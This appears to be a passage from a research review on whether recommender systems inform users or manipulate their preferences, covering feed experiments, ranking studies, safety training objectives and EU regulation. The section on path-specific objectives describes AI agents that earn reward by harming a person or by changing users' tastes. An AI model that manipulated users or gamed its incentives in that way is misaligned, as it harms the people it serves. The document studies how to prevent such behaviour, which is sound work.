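*This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) found that people's attitudes changed by about the same amount whatever order the results were in. The study gave people with mild opinions on debated topics a list of results that was balanced overall, and varied how strongly the order favoured one side. Further analysis suggested that people moved towards whichever view was more common among the results they had looked at. If so, order changes attitudes only when it determines what people read, as it often will in a long list, where few people get past the first page.

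The original experiments made it unusually easy to change people's minds, because the San Diego participants were choosing between foreign politicians in an election that was already over, and the search engine was nearly their only source of information. Voters in a real campaign also hear from friends, television and the candidates themselves, often for months. They also don't simply follow what a search engine shows them. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search*, recorded real searches and found that the news sources people went on to visit were more partisan than those in their results.

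Even at full strength, the effect needn't involve a change in preferences. A voter who reads mostly favourable pages about Gillard learns mostly good things about her, and may then vote for her because she seems to have what the voter has always wanted in a prime minister. The researchers asked for the vote after the search, when the ranking was no longer in view, but only minutes had passed and the voter's beliefs had obviously changed. A biased order could seriously harm an election in this way without changing what any voter values.

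### Three months of different feeds on Facebook

Feed experiments last longer and use people's own accounts. In late 2020, academic researchers worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to change the feeds of users who had agreed to join a study of the US presidential election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report one of the experiments in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* For three months, some users saw the newest posts first instead of those the algorithm ranked highest. This experiment included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

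The change greatly reduced the time people spent on both platforms and had a large effect on what they saw. On Facebook, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content. The researchers found no significant effect on opinions about political issues, political knowledge or affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other.

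In *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds for three months. People saw far less political news and knew less about recent events, but their political attitudes didn't change significantly.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced by about a third how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. None of eight measures of attitude changed detectably among 23,377 users. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of more than about 0.12 standard deviations, which would be 3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points.

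These results are good evidence that changing an adult's feed for three months has little effect on her politics. The researchers measured attitudes with surveys outside the feed, and the null results cover attitudes as a whole, so they count against a large change in either beliefs or preferences. They are weaker evidence about what years of ranking may already have done. Most participants had used Facebook for a long time, and removing the algorithm might not undo its earlier effects. In the earlier model of adaptive tastes, a long history takes even longer to reverse.

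The experiment's timing also complicates the comparison. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi et al., 2024) points out that Meta made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, which reduced the spread of untrustworthy news. For part of the experiment, users who kept the algorithm therefore saw less of this news than usual. The two feeds might have differed more in normal times.

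### Feeds that did change attitudes on X

Switching an algorithm on produced a different result in a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 active X users in the United States (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). The researchers randomly assigned people to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks, so some kept the feed they had been using and others switched.

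People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their views became more conservative about which policy issues mattered most, about the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and about the war in Ukraine. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarisation or on which party people said they belonged to.

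This asymmetry arose because the algorithm showed people more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow those accounts. They kept following them after the algorithm was turned off, so the posts still appeared in their chronological feeds. An effect can therefore outlast the algorithm without any lasting change in what a person values, because the accounts she followed still shape what she sees. To test for a change in preferences, researchers would have to reset the list of followed accounts or measure people who had stopped using X.

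Of these results, the change in policy priorities comes closest to a change in preferences, since it concerns what people think matters. But someone may give crime a higher priority because she now cares more about safety, or because she now believes that crime is rising. The algorithm also showed fewer posts from traditional news organisations, so people's information changed too.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed a feed more selectively in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. During the 2024 presidential campaign, they recruited 1,256 X users to install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds without X's cooperation. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some people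 and up for others.

People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The researchers compare this to about three years of change in these feelings across the United States. The effect was similar for Republicans and Democrats.

Ten days on X had an effect when three months on Facebook did not, possibly because the chronological feed on Facebook changed many things at once. It reduced uncivil posts, which might make people less hostile, but increased content from untrustworthy sources, which might make them more hostile. The extension on X changed only the kind of post most likely to affect feelings about the other party.

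Warmth towards a party is an evaluation, so this experiment comes closer to measuring preferences than one that counts clicks. But people who see fewer hostile posts may also come to believe that there are fewer hostile people. A Democrat who dislikes Republicans because she thinks most of them want to overturn elections could dislike them less after seeing less evidence of this, even if her standards stay the same. To separate changes in preferences from changes in beliefs, researchers would need to ask participants what they think members of the other party believe, as well as how they feel about them.

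### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Outside researchers can't easily change what YouTube recommends, so Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that resembled it. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, they report experiments in which nearly 9,000 people watched real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage and chose what to watch next from a set of recommendations. Some got a balanced mix, while others got mostly videos on one side.

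The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions about policy. This is what one would expect if a recommendation set affects choices much more than preferences. However, the experiments tested only short-term exposure, and the researchers say they can't rule out effects on people who watch such videos for months, or on small groups who are especially easy to influence.

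### What years of records show

Experiments rarely last more than a few months. Services have records that cover many years, but these have no randomly assigned comparison group.

*Exploring the filter bubble* (Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, 2014) used MovieLens records to test whether the films people saw became more alike over time. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) summarises the result as a significant but small fall in diversity, smaller among users who followed the site's recommendations than among those who didn't.

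If recommendations were the main cause of the narrowing, we would expect the opposite. But people decide for themselves whether to follow recommendations, and those who do may have broader tastes to begin with. The study also compared people who followed recommendations very often with people who hardly followed them, and left out those in between. And it measured the variety of films, which can narrow because a user has found out what she likes, as happened with the simulated users who got no recommendations in the earlier study of filter bubbles.

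Rystrøm looked for a change in how easily people's tastes move. He used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which Rakova and Chowdhury proposed in 2019, and applied it to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. The idea is that a recommender traps a user if she has to give it a lot of evidence before it recognises that her tastes have changed. For each reader and each category of book, such as thrillers, the calculation has three steps:

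1. Work out a score for each period by multiplying the stars she gave each book by how closely the book fits the category, then adding up the results.
2. Set an upper and a lower threshold, two standard deviations above and below the average of her recent scores.
3. Find each time her score goes from above the upper threshold to below the lower one. The Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of her scores between those two points.

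Suppose a reader's score for thrillers rises above the upper threshold, is 4, 4 and 3 in the next three periods, and then falls below the lower threshold. Her Barrier-to-Exit is 4 + 4 + 3 = 11. If the change had taken six such periods, the total would have been about twice as high.

Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over 20 years. These figures allow for how many books people rated and for differences between readers and between categories. The trend is very unlikely to be due to chance, but that doesn't show that Amazon's recommender caused it, and Rystrøm says that the study provides no "smoking gun".

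One problem is that the measure uses only ratings, and people rate books partly to advise other customers. Amazon's recommender also learns from what people browse and buy, so a reader might have shown Amazon that her tastes had changed long before she rated anything.

The measure also depends on how generously people rate. If the reader in the example rated every book higher, giving three scores of 5, 5 and 4, her barrier would rise from 11 to 14, even though she took no longer to change. A general drift towards higher ratings could therefore look like a growing barrier.

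The most serious problem is that the study leaves out the people most relevant to its question. Barrier-to-Exit is defined only for people who rated many books and whose scores crossed both thresholds, about 50,000 out of some 15 million. A reader whom the recommender had trapped completely would never cross the lower threshold, and so would be excluded.

Even a perfect version of the measure would need a baseline, because Amazon's catalogue, its customers and the book trade all changed along with Amazon's algorithms between 1998 and 2018. Comparing the trend with one from a bookseller that made no personal recommendations would help, though the two booksellers would probably have different customers.

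### The studies compared

The table includes two experiments from the previous section, one on MovieLens and one on book shopping. It leaves out the simulations, in which the researchers decided in advance how tastes would change.

| Study | Outcome | Duration | Result | Preference shift in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens belief experiment | Choice and beliefs | About six months | More viewing, small changes in belief | Not tested |
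| Book-shopping experiment | Choice | One session | Persuasion by a chatbot had a large effect | Not tested |
| Cosley and colleagues | Stated rating | Immediate | Moved towards the prediction | No, the prediction was on display |
| Adomavicius and colleagues, television and jokes | Stated rating | Immediate | Moved 0.17 to 0.35 stars per star | No, there was no delay |
| Song-pricing experiments | Payment | Immediate | Rose by 10% to 20% per star | No, there was no delay |
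| Top-N lists without ratings | Stated rating | Immediate | No detectable effect | No |
| Epstein and Robertson | Voting intention | Minutes | Support rose by about 10% to 63% across the experiments | No, people had new information |
| Draws and colleagues | Attitude | One session | Order made no difference | No |
| Facebook and Instagram feeds | Attitude | Three months | No significant effect | No |
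| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Attitude | Seven weeks | Some views became more conservative | Unclear, beliefs may explain it |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Attitude | Ten days | About 2 points out of 100 | Unclear, beliefs may explain it |
| Liu and colleagues, copy of YouTube | Choice and attitude | Short-term | Viewing changed, opinions hardly did | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Choice | Long-term records | Slightly less variety | No, there was no random assignment |
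| Rystrøm | Stated rating | 20 years of records | Barrier grew by 1.8% a year | No, there was no random assignment |

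## Which designs and rules keep a recommender on the informing side?

No single measure protects users against every way a recommendation set can change a choice, and most address only one or two.

| Measure | Influence it can reduce | Influence it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Training that gives no credit for changing users | Change of taste | Omissions, position and decoys |
| Training for the next click only | Change of taste, in part | Anything that works at once |
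| A cap on measured manipulation | Whatever the measure detects | Whatever the measure misses |
| User controls | Personalisation and features the user dislikes | Options she doesn't know about |
| Disclosure of ranking criteria | False beliefs about what a high rank means | Steering by position |
| A ban on deceptive interfaces | Misleading layouts and labels | Most choices about which items to show |
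| A ban on ranking one's own products first | Position and omissions that favour the platform's products | Favouring other sellers who pay |

### Giving no credit for changing the user

A designer who wants to reward good changes in taste and penalise bad ones must first say which tastes are good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid that question. They call part of a system's surroundings "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They then train the system so that it gains nothing from influencing the delicate part. For a recommender, the method has three steps:

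1. The designer picks a baseline for how a user's preferences would develop.
2. For each possible recommendation, a simulation predicts her later clicks as if her preferences followed the baseline, whatever the system shows her.
3. The system learns to make the recommendations that bring the most clicks by this count.

A path-specific objective counts the reward that recommendations produce through some causal paths but not others. Here, it excludes reward that comes from influencing the user's later interests.

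In the earlier example of political articles, starting with eight right-wing articles provoked the user and raised total clicks from 12 to 17.3. If the baseline is that her tastes stay the same, provoking her scores only 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.4 = 9.6, because the score excludes clicks gained by making her more partisan. Showing her left-wing articles throughout still scores 12, so the system does that instead.

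The penalties on preference shift described earlier push a system to keep users near a baseline, whereas a path-specific objective makes it indifferent to whether their preferences change. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a software agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him and earns a reward of 10, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round and earns 1. But if the person falls in by accident, the second agent takes the short path too. Similarly, a recommender with this objective would have no reason to turn someone into a gambler, but if he became one anyway, it would recommend betting content.

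Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the toy news service described earlier, where users grow more interested in whatever they see. They selected the best recommenders by scoring each one on the clicks it would have got from users with baseline preferences. Users' tastes then drifted less than under ordinary scoring, with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

Users' tastes still drifted. Even random recommendations changed them a little, and accurate ones changed them faster because an accurate system shows people the same topics more often. The method protects users only if a system with no incentive to change their tastes does little harm by accident. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and acknowledge that it seems hard to prove.

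A real service would also need a simulation, because experiments alone generally can't reveal these path-specific effects over more than one step. And the designer has to decide what is delicate. Farquhar and colleagues protected users' preferences but let the system build their loyalty to the service. Another designer might also protect beliefs, to prevent deception, but the system would then get no credit for telling users anything useful. Protecting preferences doesn't prevent decoys or omissions, which can bring clicks without changing anyone's tastes.

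### Short-sighted training and caps

Rewarding a system only for the next click is a simpler way to hide the incentive to change users. However, experiments by Krueger and colleagues showed that selecting the most successful learners can bring that incentive back.

Short-sighted training also does nothing to discourage clickbait, because clickbait works immediately. Carroll and colleagues note that many platforms seem to be considering longer-term measures of success, originally in part to reduce clickbait. Switching to such measures could replace clickbait with gradual influence that is harder to detect.

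A designer could instead let a system pursue clicks or revenue, but only with recommendation sets that stay below a limit on manipulation. The commission example shows one advantage. If users may lose no more than 2 on average compared with the best pair, a and b, the platform shows c and a. This compromise was never the best choice when the platform added commission to the user's value.

The cap can only work as well as the measure it relies on. To apply this rule, the platform would need to know how much users value a and b, which it can't learn from clicks if it never shows them. With the Manipulation Score from the Mirror simulations, a cap of 1.2 would have ruled out the list of bus, coach and flight, which scored 1.46. But the score only compares a list with the same items in another order, so a list that leaves out the user's favourite can still get a perfect 1. A system that maximises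 clicks under this cap would be rewarded for finding tricks that don't raise the score.

Like the limits on influence discussed earlier, a cap can block welcome changes, especially if any significant change in preference counts as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues criticise Zhu and colleagues for equating the two.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

A measure meant to protect users can have the opposite effect if the recommender learns from their response. Luo, Yao and Zhang report a field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), run on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep.

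From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost stopped for each user after one reminder appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

| Outcome | Campaign week | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | About +3.6% to +6.9% for eight weeks |
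| Total use | +2.18% | About +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks |
| Watching live streams | No significant change | No significant change |

Only 18.5% of the users in the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. The effect on people who received one because of the boost must therefore have been much larger than the averages in the table. The researchers estimate that these people's late-night use almost doubled during the campaign.

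A typical user gets about 400 videos a day, so one reminder seems too little to cause this directly. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to detect their interest. The reminders revealed it, and the system then adjusted what it showed. During the campaign, the share of recommendations that went to gaming videos rose by almost 4% relative to its usual level, while the share for books fell by about 2%. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in users' feeds tended to gain most, and many of the changes lasted after the boost ended.

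The random assignment makes the increase in use convincing. The explanation is less certain, because the researchers inferred what the system had learned from what it later showed. Users also became more likely to watch the recommended videos in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better matching, but can't rule out that the celebrities made people like the platform more. Their theory also predicts the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates are consistent with this, but the differences between groups could be due to chance.

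If the explanation is right, the system became better at finding videos that people would watch at three in the morning, and nobody's tastes had to change. A path-specific objective that protected preferences would then not have prevented the effect. The study didn't measure whether users were better off, but it shows that a company testing a protective measure should keep tracking both its users and its recommendations for weeks after the measure ends.

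### Controls that few people use

Settings that let users hide a topic or turn off personalisation could limit both steering and unwanted changes of taste, but people rarely customise a service even when they can. In describing its recommender, Netflix says that customers ask for as much choice as possible, but that a few compelling options presented simply work better.

People do use some controls. In the screen-time experiment described earlier, most participants set their own limits. The researchers had offered them these limits directly, whereas many services leave their controls in a settings menu, so asking people whether they want to use a control may matter as much as providing it.

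User controls don't solve the problem of omission. A traveller can ask for cheaper hotels or hotels nearer the beach, but she can't ask why the Harbour is missing if she has never heard of it.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, contains three rules that matter here:

- Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If users can choose between versions, the platform must make switching easy.
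- Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests.
- Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.

Article 27 addresses the information effect. A traveller who knows that commission influences the order can give less weight to a high position. But she may still book the first hotel she sees, and theory suggests that a visible ranking rule can leave users worse off. In the book experiment, labels did little to reduce how often people chose sponsored options. Article 38 makes it harder to target one person's weaknesses, but a list of the most popular items can still steer everyone who sees it.

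Courts and regulators have begun to enforce these rules. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed without profiling, and to keep that choice when they reopen the app. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue checkmark that once meant X had verified an account.

Neither decision was about how a platform selects the items in a feed. A preliminary finding in February 2026 came closer to that subject. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the EU's plans, describes the Commission's objections to a short-video platform's addictive design, including its infinite scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommender.

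### What counts as manipulation under the AI Act

The AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems outright, and this ban has applied since February 2025. A recommender breaches it only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
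3. Someone therefore makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate rule covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm.

The decoy in the hotel example might meet the first three conditions, but it leads the traveller to the best hotel, so it doesn't meet the fourth, which is harm. The harm condition also excludes most everyday cases in which a recommender sells someone a slightly worse product. It could include much more serious cases, such as one cited in *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025), in which a British coroner found that self-harm content on Instagram and Pinterest contributed to a teenager's death. A regulator would still have to show that the system had used a prohibited technique,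 which is difficult if the system only learned to show people more of what they had looked at.

The ban also concerns behaviour, not preferences. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticised the European Parliament's draft for this, but the final law kept the same focus. They argue that a system could change what someone wants long before it affects her behaviour, which would make the influence easy to miss. They proposed banning the purposeful distortion of preferences as well. But to enforce that, a regulator would need a baseline for how preferences should have developed, and researchers disagree about what that baseline should be.

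Krook raises a similar problem with chatbots. The Act covers harm that builds up over time, but he doubts it will prevent harm from a long series of conversations that each seem insignificant. A year of recommendations could cause harm in the same way, without any single screen that a regulator could identify as the cause.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on it. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would ban any trader from running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The similar ban in the Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer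 or data protection law already covers. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some widespread infringements.

The proposal also covers features that keep people using a service. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that it and the proposed KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Digital Fairness Act* that services would have to let users turn off features that companies designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it. 张 gives autoplay and rewards for daily use as examples.

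Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would also clarify that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". Consumer law could therefore protect a person's decision to keep scrolling as well as her decision to buy.

Critics disagree about whether the proposal goes too far or not far enough. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "excessive" use could also cover books and television. Apple, Google and TikTok argued during the consultation that existing law already dealt with the harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*.

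Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but thinks it leaves users with too much to do. The evidence on user controls supports this criticism. An off switch will help few people if they have to look for it, so the default setting for these features may matter more than whether a switch exists.

### Platforms that rank their own products first

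Competition law has had more direct effects on rankings. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own price-comparison service at the top of its search results and using algorithms that pushed rival services down. On average, the highest-ranked rival appeared on the fourth page. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

In 2022 Amazon settled an EU investigation into its Buy Box, the offer it displays most prominently for each product. Amazon agreed to treat all sellers equally when choosing that offer, and to display a second offer if it differed enough from the first in price or delivery. The second promise changes the recommendation set. Two different offers, like the pair a and b in the earlier example, can suit customers whom a single offer would disappoint.

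The Digital Markets Act bans the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, from ranking their own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. In March 2025 the European Commission told Google's parent company of its preliminary view that Google Search was breaking this rule.

These rules protect fair competition, so regulators don't have to prove that a platform deceived anyone or changed anyone's tastes. They can address both leaving options out and steering users by the order in which options appear, but only when the platform favours itself.

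### Would leaving out the best hotel break the law?

Suppose the booking site leaves out the Harbour because the hotel pays no commission, and everything the site says about the other hotels is true. None of the decisions above settles this case, so the answers in the table are inferences from the rules.

| Rule | Would the omission breach it? |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of ranking parameters | Yes, if commission is a main criterion and the site doesn't disclose it |
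| Digital Services Act ban on deceptive interfaces | Doubtful, because it excludes practices that consumer law covers |
| Existing consumer law and the proposed Digital Fairness Act | Probably, if the page implies that these are the best hotels available |
| AI Act ban on manipulation | No, because booking a slightly worse hotel is not significant harm |
| Digital Markets Act ban on self-preferencing | No, unless the site is a gatekeeper and left out the Harbour to favour its own service |

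The site could therefore avoid most of the legal risk without showing the Harbour. It could disclose in its terms that it lists only hotels that pay commission, and change the heading from "Best hotels for you" to "Hotels from our partners". A traveller who read this would know the list was incomplete but still wouldn't know about the Harbour. Requiring the site to show the best hotel would help her more, but a regulator would then have to decide which hotel was best for each traveller.

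Checking whether commission had affected the selection would be easier. A regulator could ask the site to rerun its ranking as if every hotel paid the same commission, and see whether the Harbour appeared. This test could still miss the omission if the model had learned from old booking records, in which the Harbour has no bookings because the site never showed it.
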